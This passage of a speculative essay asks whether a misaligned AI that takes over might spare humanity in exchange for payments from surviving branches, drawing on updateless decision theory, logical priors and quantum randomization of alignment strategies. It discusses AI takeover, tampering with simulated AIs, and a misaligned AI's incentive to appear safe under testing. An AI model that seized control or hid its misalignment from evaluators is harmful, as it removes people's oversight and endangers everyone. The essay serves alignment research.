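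He is more cautious about such payment. He finds it plausible that almost nobody, including surviving humans in other branches, wants to rescue us, because they have better uses for their resources. But it could be enough if a tiny fraction of them spent a non-trivial part of what they own. Even if alignment is very hard, he thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about things like human survival, because there may well be aliens more competent than us. He also warns that the AI would have to care about such payments, and it isn't obvious that it would.

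A commenter on the notes gave very different numbers, and thought all these reasons together could justify at most 10% to 15%. The commenter put trade with surviving human branches at about 1%, because a takeover that happened here was probably overdetermined and the survivors would be too sparse to offer much. The commenter gave aliens 5% to 10%, including those the AI would actually meet, but thought they would have to be kind in a very specific way, minding that humans in particular were gone even if they could create a trillion happy beings elsewhere. Soares has the same doubt about strangers. It would be less serious if the aliens were trading for insurance, because they would then be following a policy that also protected them.

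Greenblatt estimates a lower price than Matolcsi because he thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the AI by less than a month, rather than a year. With a month's delay and Hanson's distances, survivors who pay a millionth of their resources need to make up about 1 civilization in 1,600 if the neighbors are close and 1 in 16,000 if they are far away. Keeping people alive only as computer copies might take a trillionth of the AI's resources or less, in which case one surviving civilization in a million could pay for it.

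Small payments might not be enough to save humans, and Greenblatt gives about a 20% chance that a small motivation would fail. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of everything it values, or it might never get around to something that matters so little to it. Several AIs might also be racing to expand and be unable to coordinate, so any one that stopped to protect humans would lose much of its territory to the others. If an AI has to give up 1% of what it would otherwise own to spare people, then at least about 1 civilization in 100 has to survive to make up the loss, and at that rate the survivors have to give up everything.

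## Can an AI trade with worlds that logic rules out?

Suppose alignment is so hard that almost nobody succeeds at it. The facts about algorithms are the same everywhere, so too few humans on other quantum branches or aliens on distant planets would survive to pay an AI for sparing us. The only people who could have paid would live in a world where alignment is easy, which is as impossible as a world where pi has a different millionth digit.

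Some decision theorists think a rational agent might keep a bargain with such people anyway. Their argument starts from a thought experiment about a coin.

### A bet after the coin has landed

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) imagines a being called Omega that never lies and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of Omega before, and you will never meet it again.

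Paying now seems pointless, because the coin has landed and you will never get the $10,000. But if someone had described the game to you before the toss, you would have wanted to be a person who pays. A payer is equally likely to win $10,000 or lose $100, which is worth $4,950 on average, while a refuser always gets nothing. With some warning, you could have committed yourself to paying by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. Nesov asks whether you should pay even though you had no warning.

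One reader replaced Omega with Bob, your neighbor and friend. A lottery company has two $100 tickets left, and one of them is certain to win $10,000. You are out, so Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Another reader thought you owed Bob the $100, since the ticket's expected value was $5,000 when he bought it. A third pointed out that you have a friendship to protect with Bob but not with Omega.

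If Omega tosses a quantum coin, the coin also lands heads in branches with half the total weight. In those branches, a near-copy of you receives $10,000 because you are someone who pays. If you care about that copy, paying $100 is a good trade, like giving up one planet here for ten elsewhere. Nesov ruled out this reason for paying by adding that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches. Almost no copies then receive the $10,000, so the only remaining reason to pay is that paying was the better policy before the toss.

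### The same bet on a digit of pi

Six months later, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin with a digit of pi. Omega says that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 for an even digit. The digit is the same in every branch, so nobody receives the $10,000 in any of them.

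Omega also has more trouble making its prediction. With a coin, it can simulate you seeing tails and check whether you pay. But you can calculate a digit of pi yourself. Suppose Omega asks about the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and you pay only when the digit is odd. Omega needs to predict what you would do if the digit were even. If it runs an exact copy of you, the copy calculates 5 and pays, so Omega gives you $10,000. The same would happen with any odd digit, and with any even digit you would refuse and lose nothing.

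Nesov's Omega avoids the trick by editing the copy. It finds the step in your reasoning that works out whether the digit is odd, replaces the answer with "even", and runs the edited version, which refuses to pay, so you get nothing. Nesov thinks Omega does the same with a coin, replacing a memory of heads with a memory of tails.

A commenter asked what Omega would do if the bet depended on whether 1 is even. The commenter argued that there is no objective answer to how you would behave if 1 were even, so the result depends on how Omega decides to edit you. The reply was that some facts are easier to isolate than others. A digit of pi has almost no connection with anything else a person believes, but whether 1 is even affects nearly all of arithmetic.

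The commenter also pointed out that Omega could ask the easier question of what you would do if someone *told* you that the digit was even. Omega can answer that by running you with the message as input. This works only for people who can't check the message or don't bother to.

We can also make sense of the bet by supposing that Omega chooses the digit's position at random. About half of all the digits are even, so someone who always pays gains an average of $4,950 in real money per meeting. This is a good reason to pay if such bets are common. The argument is weaker for alignment, because whether alignment is hard is a single fact. To apply it there, we would need a long list of similar bargains, about half of which turned out in the AI's favor.

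### How far back should an agent go?

Nesov's view on the $100 conflicts with standard theories of rational choice. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, recommends refusing to pay. So does evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action is evidence for. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends paying.

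An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that lists what to do after every possible observation. It scores each policy by adding up

P(w) × U(w, policy)

over all the possible worlds w, where P(w) is the probability it gave to the world before observing anything and U is how much it likes what happens there if it follows the policy. Then it follows the best policy. When Omega says "tails", the agent looks up what its policy recommends for tails, but it does not change P.

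When reasoning about coin flips, an agent can naturally start from its beliefs before any observations. It has no such starting point for logic, because it needs logic to add up the payoffs. An agent that treated every logical fact as unknown wouldn't know that $10,000 is more than $100. So it has to take some logical facts for granted and treat others as open, and the theory doesn't specify which.

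Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has illustrated the difficulty with his own life. He had no doubt that he should evaluate decisions from something like his state of knowledge in 2012, after he had begun to think about these arguments. He was much less sure whether to go back to 2011, when he was just starting, or to an idealized version of the first time his beliefs made sense as a whole. He could go back further, to before he knew much about his own values, or to "a state where I'm ignorant about basic arithmetic facts".

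*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues for going back a long way. An AI has to write a program that will later face Nesov's bet on the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI keeps whatever the program wins. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay. This is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI should write a program that pays. The program must then pay even when the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

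*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests a compromise. The smart program should inherit a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for facts that its makers couldn't calculate, and use it for bargains like Nesov's, even if it has calculated the digit. For an ordinary bet on the same digit, it should calculate the digit and bet accordingly.

A commenter on Soares's essay against decision-theoretic hope wondered about an agent reasoning from so far back that it doesn't know which agent it is. A paperclip maximizer in that position could turn out to be a human, so it would have a reason to treat humans well without any payment. The commenter hadn't thought about it much and said that it might be crazy. But the idea implies that an AI's starting point could determine whether it kills everyone or shares the universe.

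### What logical induction supplies

Ordinary probability theory can't provide a logical prior, because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of her beliefs. Bloom and Demski explain in *Logical Uncertainty* that she has to know what a hypothesis implies before she can use evidence to judge it. Such a reasoner would already know every digit of pi. Yuan (2016) introduces the problem in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* with our earlier example, the 10^100th digit of pi. The sensible answer is to give each of the ten possible digits a 10% chance, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this.

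In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Soares, published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved or disproved. It works like a stock market. Every statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is proved and nothing if it is disproved, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10%. Each day, a theorem-proving program settles a few more statements. The traders are all the computer programs that can choose their trades reasonably quickly. The method sets each day's prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount of money.

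This makes the prices sensible in the long run. If statements of a certain kind always turned out to be true, some trader would get rich by buying shares in them cheaply, so their price has to rise, often long before anyone proves them. Probably no fast program can predict which late digits of pi are 7s, so a share in the claim that a particular late digit is a 7 ends up costing about 10 cents.

The prices on any given day are the probabilities of a reasoner who has done a certain amount of thinking, so an updateless agent could use the prices from, say, day 1,000 as its logical prior. But the method gives no rule for choosing the day, so Christiano's question remains. Early prices may be nonsense, because the guarantee applies only in the long run, and by a later day the market may already have settled the fact that the agent wants to treat as open.

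An updateless agent also has to work out what would happen if a false statement were true. If a digit is 8 and also odd, then some number is both even and odd, and ordinary logic lets us derive anything from a contradiction. We could then prove both that Omega would pay a million dollars and that it would pay nothing.

The market doesn't help with this either. A conditional bet, such as "if the digit is odd, Omega will pay", is called off if the digit is even. Once someone has proved that it is even, a trader can offer absurd odds on what Omega would have done, and nobody can profit by correcting them. The conditional prices are most likely to be sensible before the proof is found. As far as I know, nobody has a satisfactory theory of reasoning from premises known to be false.

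### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) presents a version of the puzzle that is closer to the bargain over humanity. A paperclip maximizer wakes up, and Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, so Omega has put it in charge of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staple maximizer in charge of a universe that could produce either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The paperclip maximizer checks the digit and confirms that it is odd.

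A staple maximizer then asks the paperclip maximizer to hand over the universe, because they would both have agreed to such a swap before either knew the digit. At that point, the paperclip maximizer could expect 5 × 10^19 paperclips from the swap and 5 × 10^9 from keeping control. But now that it knows the digit, it would be giving up every paperclip that could ever exist.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter thought the paperclip maximizer should keep the universe, because the staple maximizer has nothing to offer. Another asked what the paperclip maximizer should do if it heard about the arrangement before it could calculate the digit, and could replace itself with an AI that would hand over control. It seems that it should replace itself, in which case refusing to hand over control later looks like a mistake. The first commenter changed his mind more than once and finally wrote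 that he no longer knew the right answer. The other said he was similarly unsure.

### What both sides would have to do

In the case of AI takeover, Ben from earlier gives a 20% chance that alignment is easy (q = 0.999) and an 80% chance that it is hard (q = 10^-12). Suppose that the AI and the survivors both follow the policy they would have chosen with Ben's beliefs. The AI then gives up a planet in nearly all of the cases where alignment is hard and collects a payment in nearly all of the cases where it is easy, so it comes out ahead if the survivors pay more than about four planets. Compensating it for a year's delay would take less than a billionth of what the survivors own.

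This takes far fewer resources than any deal the survivors could arrange if the AI cared only about payments that exist. When q is a trillionth, even survivors who gave up everything couldn't make up for a year's delay. The commenter JamesFaville made a similar point about Soares's 2^-75. He argued that if agents don't update on the logical facts that determine whether humanity succeeds, the relevant probability is closer to Soares's ordinary estimate of the odds. He imagined agents who would take into account every physical fact about a civilization up to roughly the present, but not the logical facts that, combined with those physical facts, determine whether it solves alignment.

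If the AI instead works out that alignment is hard and acts on that knowledge, it refuses the trade, because the favorable average came almost entirely from a world where alignment is easy, which does not exist.

The survivors on the other side of the trade have the same problem. Given that they succeeded, Ben's beliefs imply only about a 4 in a trillion chance that alignment is hard. Sparing the humans in their own failed branches would take about a thousandth of a planet, so if they give up four planets, practically all of that is for people who could never have existed.

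| | Survivors keep to the original policy | Survivors act on what they now know |
|---|---|---|
| **AI keeps to the original policy** | In the hard world, the AI spares people | The AI predicts that nobody would pay, and refuses |
| **AI acts on what it now knows** | The survivors predict that it would refuse, and don't pay | No trade |

The trade works only if both sides are updateless about logic. Even an updateless AI has no reason to be generous to people who wouldn't have paid it, and even updateless survivors have no reason to pay an AI that would have killed people in the hard world.

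Greenblatt compared his insurance pool to a counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, but the pool requires less. In one of his examples, each planet thinks its chance of a takeover is 50%, but with further thought it could find out that the chance is either almost 0 or almost 100%. All the planets would like to make a deal before doing that thinking. If some planets turn out to be safe, they exist and can pay, so an AI on a doomed planet actually gains from the deal, and only the payers have to ignore what they have learned.

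### Could ignorance or deception do the job?

An AI that hasn't worked out whether alignment is hard can accept the average odds without being updateless. This is one reason Matolcsi wants the AI to bind itself immediately after taking over.

Survivors could also try to keep an AI ignorant of humanity's chances. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests tampering with simulated AIs so that they underestimate those chances. This resembles how Nesov's Omega edits its copies. A reader of Nesov's post noticed that an agent facing that Omega can't tell whether its calculation came out as "even" because the digit is even or because Omega changed the answer, so it should act as if it didn't know whether the digit is even.

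Suppose each surviving branch in the easy world runs one simulated takeover and makes the AI in it conclude that q is a trillionth. With Ben's beliefs, an AI that concludes this should think there is about a 20% chance that somebody has tampered with it, which is above the 1/11 needed to accept ten planets. The AI only has to doubt its own arithmetic and have no way of checking it, so it doesn't have to care about impossible worlds. Matolcsi wasn't sure it would be ethical to tamper with a mind like this.

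However, neither method solves the survivors' side of the problem. They know that alignment is easy because they have already succeeded, so they would be running the simulations and paying the AIs to protect people in a world they know is impossible. The best hope is that very few of them would have to do it. If 8 billion people have equal shares, as before, seven of them could make up for a year's delay by giving everything they own, or about 640 could by giving 1%. A few hundred people out of billions might well keep an old promise to do this, or follow updateless decision theory because they think it's right, but the AI would have to predict that they would.

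### Is it rational to care about impossible worlds?

One commenter on Matolcsi's essay said that he cares only about the real world. The usual reason for acting as if other worlds mattered is that a person's choices should be consistent over time, and he saw no independent reason to accept that. Another commenter was puzzled by this, and asked why someone who cares only about the real world, if there is only one, would want to restrict the choices of their later self, who wants the same things and knows more.

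The first commenter's answer used the story of Parfit's hitchhiker. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach a cash machine. Once there, he would be better off keeping his money. But beforehand he wants to be someone who will pay, so his earlier and later selves have different incentives.

Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't support the bargain with an impossible world. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay dies in the desert, but an AI that refuses to spare people in the world where alignment is hard loses nothing.

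Another commenter offered a better argument for paying, using a symmetrical version of Omega's game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if you would have handed over $100 had the coin landed the other way. Someone who pays always ends up $9,900 richer, while someone who cares only about the actual result of the toss always ends up with nothing. Caring about the other outcome therefore makes people richer in the actual one. But the bargain over humanity isn't symmetrical, because the AI gives in the hard world, the survivors give in the easy world, and neither receives anything in the world where it gives.

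A commenter on Matolcsi's essay, apparently Wei Dai, who invented updateless decision theory, wrote that he no longer fully endorsed it. He still thought it better than any other specific theory he knew of, but said it had open problems and might eventually be replaced. He wrote that if his future self followed it, that would be because he still believed in it then, not because of a promise made today. He was even more opposed to building it into AIs, which might then never abandon it. His doubts make it less likely that the survivors would keep their side of the bargain, which depends on future people still accepting the theory after thinking about it for a long time.

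### Soares on reading the fine print

Soares accepts much of updateless reasoning, but he thinks people are wrong to describe it in terms of commitments made in ignorance. He would pay the driver in Parfit's story even if he had never promised to, because when he imagines not paying at the cash machine, he imagines dying in the desert. For the same reason, he expects some successful civilizations to pay for their own failed branches without a promise. Greenblatt agreed, and said he talks about commitments only because they are easier to understand.

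Soares says that nobody has a good account of how to be updateless about logic. He suggests thinking of Omega as buying a decision that doesn't depend on the digit of pi. You can calculate the digit, as long as you don't use it in this decision. On this view, you should accept if Omega pays you more than using the digit would be worth.

Suppose the survivors offer Ben's AI ten planets. If they paid it no matter what it would do in the hard world, it would refuse there, accept in the easy world, and gain about 2.0 planets on average. If it ignores what it knows about q, it gives up a planet in the hard world too, and its average gain falls by 0.8 to about 1.2. But if the survivors pay only AIs that ignore q, it can gain either 1.2 planets or nothing, so it should accept in both worlds.

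This makes the bargain look reasonable for an AI that can set q aside. Soares thinks that might be possible for a late digit of pi, if you are sure that nobody picked the digit to cheat you. But if a fact is closely tied to your basic ability to reason, he would refuse the offer. He compares it to a contract that becomes void if you read the fine print or think about it too hard. He was writing about civilizations that would have to ignore their own competence.

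The difficulty of alignment probably falls somewhere between these cases. An AI uses the relevant facts about machine learning to understand where it came from, to predict what people would have done, and to design successors that share its goals. To make a decision that didn't depend on these facts, it would have to find every place where its reasoning uses them. If alignment were easy, the training that produced this AI might have produced an aligned one instead, so it may be hard even to describe what this AI would do in that world.

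### Too many impossible bidders

If an AI accepts offers from people who couldn't exist, it may receive many of them, and Soares said this would make the market much more competitive. He imagined nonexistent aliens asking the AI whether it had ever worried that it didn't exist, then offering it favorable terms in their world if it gave humans a pleasant ending in this one. He didn't expect the AI to agree, because most people don't worry that they don't exist, and he doubted that the AIs we build would either.

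Some of those offers could cancel out. A commenter on Nesov's original post invented "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you thought the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega was more than about one third, you would do better to be someone who refuses. Another reader replied that Omega should get more weight because it has appeared in the story and No-mega hasn't.

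That reply also works to some extent for humans. An AI that takes over has read a great deal by people who don't want to die and a few essays by people who say they would pay an AI to spare us. It has much less evidence for an impossible civilization that would pay it to kill us. Other impossible civilizations might still want the planet for other reasons and outbid a few hundred conscientious humans. Nobody knows how to compare these bids, since that would require reasoning from false premises about all the bidders at once.

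### An AI that already knows

The most serious practical objection is that an AI may work out whether alignment is hard before it ever thinks about the bargain. People today don't know the answer, but an AI that can defeat humanity probably understands machine learning much better than they do. If it learns the answer first, there will never have been a time when it wanted the trade.

A strict updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan in the past, as one commenter on Wei Dai's problem explained. It can put aside what it knows now, work out what it would have chosen without that knowledge, and do that. But this again raises the question of which knowledge to put aside, and an AI that was never ignorant while it was considering the trade has no earlier point of view to use as a guide.

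The argument about makers in the workshop notes doesn't settle whether an AI would make such trades either. People who know little would want to build a smart AI that trades with worlds that logic rules out, and human makers would especially want one that spared them. But a misaligned AI didn't turn out as its makers wanted, and training might not give it any logical prior.

An AI could choose to adopt a suitable policy if it rewrote itself or built a successor before it knew how hard alignment was. The argument about the program and the millionth digit implies that it would then have a reason to make the successor keep the bargain after learning the answer. But an AI has to understand a good deal about alignment before it can build a successor that reliably keeps any commitment, and by then it may already know how unlikely its makers were to succeed.

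## Could people randomize decisions so that outcomes differ across branches?

People could use a quantum random number to choose an alignment method. Whether a particular method works is the same fact in every branch, but the number comes out differently in different branches, so whichever method works, some branches will have used it. The people in those branches will exist and have resources to trade, so nobody would need to trade with impossible worlds.

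Suppose a misaligned AI will take control unless people correctly guess whether the 10^100th digit of pi is odd or even. If they guess "odd" in every branch, either all the branches survive or none do. If they let a quantum coin choose the guess, half the branches survive, measured by branch weight. Each person has a 50% chance of survival either way, but the coin guarantees that some people survive to bargain for the others. An AI that takes over still has a reason to trade after it works out the digit, because people guessed right in the other half of the branches.

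### Splitting the timeline

Nuño Sempere's *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), a post on his blog Measure is unceasing, proposes using quantum randomness to make outcomes differ across branches. He considered a catastrophe with a 50% chance of killing everybody. If it strikes either every branch or none, the chance that at least one branch survives is 50%. If a quantum measurement splits history in two and the halves face independent 50% risks, that chance rises to 75%, but each person's chance of dying is still 50%.

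The randomized decision has to be big enough to change the risk. Randomizing the color of a house would achieve nothing, because the same AI would kill the occupants whatever the color. Sempere suggested that a large funder could use a quantum die to decide whether to invest in OpenAI. He also considered adding randomness everywhere and hoping that some of it would matter, for example by persuading random.org, a website that supplies random numbers, to use a quantum source. The one small precedent he knew of was a summer program called ESPR, which had accepted some of its students by quantum chance, probably in 2019.

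Sempere later added a note that he was "no longer as excited". One reader had argued that there are so many branches that some would almost certainly survive anyway. Another had pointed out that molecular noise affects which genes children inherit, so histories should diverge within a few centuries without deliberate randomization. The first argument means that Sempere's goal of at least one surviving branch doesn't require randomizing. But survivors need weight to pay for anything, so a better goal is to raise the surviving share in cases where it would otherwise be tiny.

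*Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio*, a forum essay, uses a trolley example to show why it matters whether survivors can help. In each of ten identical universes, a copy of the same surgeon is tied to trolley tracks and can press one of two buttons. Button A has a 10% chance of stopping the trolley, but it does the same thing in all ten universes. Button B uses a quantum random number and is certain to stop the trolley in exactly one universe. Both save one life on average. But if there is a probability p that the surviving surgeon can reach the other universes and revive the other nine, button B saves 1 + 9p lives on average. Button B is then better unless pressing it has a downside worse than losing 9p lives.

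The essay describes a hypothetical machine for traveling between universes, which may well be impossible. Paying an AI would serve the same purpose without anyone having to travel.

### Students who don't know their turn

*“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, another forum post, recommends randomizing for a different reason. In a puzzle from decision theory, Death tells a man in Damascus that it will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted his choice perfectly and will be waiting in the city he chooses. If he lets a truly random device choose, he has an even chance of surviving.

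The post compares this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if life is common. Perhaps every young civilization makes the same fatal mistake because it looks sensible at the time. We are probably typical, so we would make it too. The post therefore suggests choosing at random which technologies to develop and which to abandon.

Randomizing can't be a very good remedy. If 100 civilizations have died and randomizing saved 1 in 10, we would see about ten survivors and there would be no paradox. The post concludes that the chance of success is at most about 1 in 100, which is roughly the chance of getting seven random yes-or-no choices right (1 in 128). Randomizing could also be the fatal mistake, if civilizations die because they lack the technologies they gave up, so the post suggests first tossing a coin to decide whether to randomize at all. It also notes that AI can't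 explain the paradox by itself, because an AI that killed its makers would spread through space.

A commenter objected that randomness was the wrong lesson. Suppose you have to guess which fruit an examiner is thinking of, and you know that an equally clever student has already guessed wrong. That student probably said "apple", so you should name the next most likely fruit. The commenter withdrew the objection after considering students who don't know whether they are first or second. Those students all reason alike, so they would all give the same answer unless they randomized.

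We can put numbers on this. Suppose the fruit is an apple with probability 60% and a banana with probability 40%, and the second student takes the exam only if the first one fails. If both always say "apple", somebody passes 60% of the time. If each says "apple" 60% of the time and "banana" 40% of the time, both are wrong with probability

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24,

so somebody passes 76% of the time. No other mixture does better. Branches that split recently are in the same position as these students, since people in all of them have the same evidence and tend to reach the same conclusion.

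### A number from a pulsar

A forum post from 2025 applied the idea to AI. Its author concluded from the debate over Matolcsi's essay that a few surviving civilizations could do a lot of good for the others. The author proposed that everyone look up a public random number on an agreed date. If it was above the 95th percentile, they would all adopt the strategy of MIRI, Soares's institute, which is extremely pessimistic about alignment. They would do what Soares and Yudkowsky recommended, with less argument and more urgency. If they told a researcher that her AI company did more harm than good, for example, she would quit. Anyone more reluctant could use the 99th percentile instead. The author wasn't sure that the plan made sense.

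The number has to be public because everyone needs to get the same result. If five companies each drew their own number, all five numbers would be above the 95th percentile in only about 1 branch in 3.2 million. A shared number would be above it in 1 branch in 20.

The post attributes its method to "Dawson et al.", almost certainly a reference to *Physical Publicly Verifiable Randomness from Pulsars* (Dawson, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022). A pulsar is the spinning remnant of a dead star, and it sends a pulse of radio waves toward Earth on every turn. The pulses arrive at very regular intervals, but their brightness varies unpredictably.

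Dawson and colleagues used simultaneous recordings of one pulsar from two telescopes, Parkes in Australia and FAST in China. They wrote a 1 for each pulse brighter than the median and a 0 for each dimmer one. The digits from the two telescopes differed for 42 of 3,844 pulses, or 1.1%. At that rate, ten-digit binary numbers read at two observatories would differ more than a tenth of the time.

To reduce errors, the researchers also took one bit from each block of 100 pulses, using only blocks with a clear majority of bright or dim pulses. The telescopes then agreed on every bit they both recorded, but they shared only nine bits in about 18 minutes. Ten bits are enough to pick out 5% of the possible numbers almost exactly, so at that rate the draw would take about 20 minutes.

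Dawson and colleagues suggest that a participant who dreaded one of the results might cheat by nudging borderline pulses to one side of the median, or by faking interference so that the others discard an inconvenient pulse. They recommend that the observatories publish their readings almost immediately and that neutral observatories check them. Everyone could also pass the final sequence through a one-way mathematical function, so that a cheater couldn't tell which change would produce the number they wanted.

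Kaur, Hobbs and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Unlocking the hidden potential of pulsar astronomy* that a dish 10 meters across could detect single pulses from Vela, the brightest pulsar, so checking wouldn't require a giant telescope. However, the Astrobites article on the method, *Pulsars* (2022), notes that observers on opposite sides of the Earth can't watch the same pulsar at the same time.

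The draw still works even though the pulses that arrive on the chosen date will have left the pulsar hundreds of years earlier, because nothing on Earth has responded to them yet. Among the branches that contain an Earth exactly like today's, different pulses are on their way. This assumes that chance quantum events affect a pulse's brightness, as they affect the weather. That seems likely, but it isn't proven just because no theory can predict the pulses.

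A quantum device in a laboratory would remove this doubt. In June 2025, researchers published a method in *Nature* that lets the public check whether anybody has tampered with a random number generator, which in their case measures entangled photons, as Science News reported in *There's no cheating this random number generator*. An ordinary computer formula would not work, because it gives the same result in every branch where it starts from the same number.

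### Two strategies, one of which works

Suppose exactly one of two strategies, A and B, works, and it works in every branch that uses it. People give A a 60% chance of working and B a 40% chance. If they choose A in every branch, their chance of success is 60%, but if A fails, no one survives in any branch.

Now suppose they let a quantum draw choose B in 5% of branches. Their chance of success is

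0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59.

This is one percentage point lower, but there are now survivors either way. They hold 95% of the branch weight if A is right and 5% if B is right. If B is right, there are 19 failed branches for every surviving one, and the survivors would have to pay about four billionths of what they own to make up for a year's delay in all the failed branches.

The value of the draw depends on how much people value being spared. Let full success count as 1 and extinction as 0, and let v be the value of a branch where an AI has taken over but leaves humans alive. If the AI accepts the payment, the draw is worth 0.59 + 0.41v, while always choosing A is worth 0.60. Randomizing is better when v is greater than 0.01/0.41, or about 0.024. Someone who thinks a normal life on an Earth surrounded by an AI's empire is at least a fortieth as good as full success should prefer the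 draw.

The 5% is larger than necessary. If the draw chooses B in a share r of branches, drawing is the better option when v is greater than r/(2 + r). A smaller r makes the draw attractive to people who place less value on being spared, but each survivor will have to pay more if B is right.

| Share of branches that use B | Chance of success | Payment for a year's delay if B is right | Randomizing wins if v is above |
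|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 1 part in 260 million | 2.4% |
| 1% | 59.8% | 1 part in 50 million | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 59.98% | 1 part in 5 million | 0.05% |

Even in the last row, survivors would pay only one five-millionth of what they own. So the 99.9th percentile would achieve nearly as much as the 95th while sacrificing about a fiftieth as much success. The higher share would be safer if sparing people turned out to be a much greater loss to the AI than a year's delay.

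The draw also makes it easier to find payers who know whom they are paying for. The survivors would have split from the failed branches on the day of the draw and would know which strategy the others had adopted, so they could simulate that strategy to see what sort of AI it produced. Many of them would also remember agreeing to the draw and would have friends and relatives in the failed branches. They would still have to honor a promise after they were safe, but they would be much closer to the victims than the people of dath ilan would be.

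### Is the draw worth holding?

Critics who say history is already random enough may be right about some decisions. If a board is evenly divided, accidents probably send a good share of branches each way, and a random draw adds little. But if nearly everyone in charge has strong reasons to prefer A, they might choose B in only 1 branch in a million. A draw that chose B in 1 branch in 1,000 would then make survivors a thousand times more common if B is right. Those survivors could compensate the AI for a year's delay with less than a millionth of what they own, which wouldn't have been enough without the draw. However, people who all agree on A are also the least likely to think they need a draw.

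Another objection is that some branches will fail because they followed a strategy that people there thought was worse. The expected loss is larger when the strategies' chances of success are further apart. If people give A a 90% chance of being right and B a 10% chance, a 5% chance of drawing B lowers the overall chance of success from 90% to 86%, and is better than always choosing A only if v is above 29%. A 0.1% chance of drawing B is better if v is above only 0.8%. Strong confidence in A is therefore a reason to give B a smaller chance, but not necessarily to rule it out.

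Choosing between strategies at random can't give a higher chance of success than always using the best one. One reader of Sempere's post thought that taking chances might improve the odds. Suppose saving the world takes 500 units of progress and people can expect only 100. A 1% chance of 501 units is better than a guarantee of 409. This is a reason to choose a risky strategy, and if that strategy has the best chance, every branch should use it.

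People who value resources linearly lose by randomizing. For a total utilitarian, v is close to 0, so the draw gives up a percentage point of expected success for almost no benefit. People who care only that humanity survives somewhere don't need a draw either, because it almost certainly does. The proposal appeals to people in between, who want as many people alive today as possible to survive. The 2025 post also predicted that it would appeal to people who care about the average quality of life, since survivors could create many happy lives or pay AIs to cause less suffering.

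### Who would obey the number?

Companies and governments would have to act on the number, whatever it was. A company might have to abandon a product worth billions of dollars because a distant star was slightly brighter than usual. Its rivals would be tempted to wait for it to stop and then carry on themselves. A company could also sign up without meaning it, since in 95% of branches it would never have to keep its promise.

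Suppose strategy B needs five companies to obey, and each independently does so in half the branches. A random draw with a 5% chance of choosing B would then put it into effect in 1 branch in 640. That is more than the 1 in 5,000 needed for survivors who pay a millionth to make up for a year's delay. But whether a company obeys probably depends more on money and competition than on chance, and those are much the same in all branches that split recently. If any of the five would refuse in every branch, B would never take effect.

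A single company could more realistically randomize a decision it fully controls, such as which of two safety methods to use on its next model. Even then, if managers ended up with the method they thought was worse, they would have to explain to their staff and investors why they were using it.

The scheme also assumes many worlds or something similar, such as an infinite space in which distant copies of the Earth draw different numbers. If there is only one history, the draw just makes success slightly less likely. Someone who gives the whole picture only a 5% chance of being right should hold a 5% draw only if v is above 49%, which few people would accept. For a 0.1% draw, v only has to be above 1%, so even a skeptic might think the draw worth holding.

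### Random seeds for training

*Everett Insurance as a Misalignment Backup* proposes feeding quantum random numbers into AI training, a version that would need almost no cooperation. The author gives many worlds a 5% chance of being true. The numbers could be used, for example, in dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. This would take a few lines of code, and the author found services that sold quantum random numbers for about half a cent per request.

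Chang and colleagues found that rounding differences already cause training results to vary, so quantum seeds would probably have little effect unless engineers had made training completely repeatable by forcing their machines to add numbers in a fixed order.

The author also worried that people would work less on alignment if they thought other branches would save them. Customers might not want an AI that behaves differently for no apparent reason, so the author suggested converting the random numbers to leave most seeds with ordinary behavior and produce large variations in only a few.

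Another forum proposal would test an AI with the Elitzur–Vaidman bomb tester, a quantum experiment that can show that a bomb is live with only a small risk of setting it off. This would check whether the AI is safe, not vary people's strategies between branches, and a misaligned AI would have a strong incentive to appear safe.

### When the strategies share a flaw

Randomizing helps only if the strategies would fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that neither A nor B works, a 42% chance that only A works and a 28% chance that only B works. The 5% draw now lowers the chance of success from 42% to 41.3%, and it is still better than always choosing A if v is above 2.4%. But if neither strategy works, everyone dies in every branch with or without the draw. After a takeover, there would be about a 51% chance that neither could have worked. If people had put that chance at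 90% beforehand, it would rise to 96%, and an AI that worked out the facts would usually find that no humans had survived in any branch to pay it.

Strategies can share flaws that are hard to notice. Two training methods may look different, yet both reward an AI for seeming to have humane goals. Two runs of one method with different seeds have even more in common. Adding a third or fourth strategy to the random draw helps only if it might work when the others fail.

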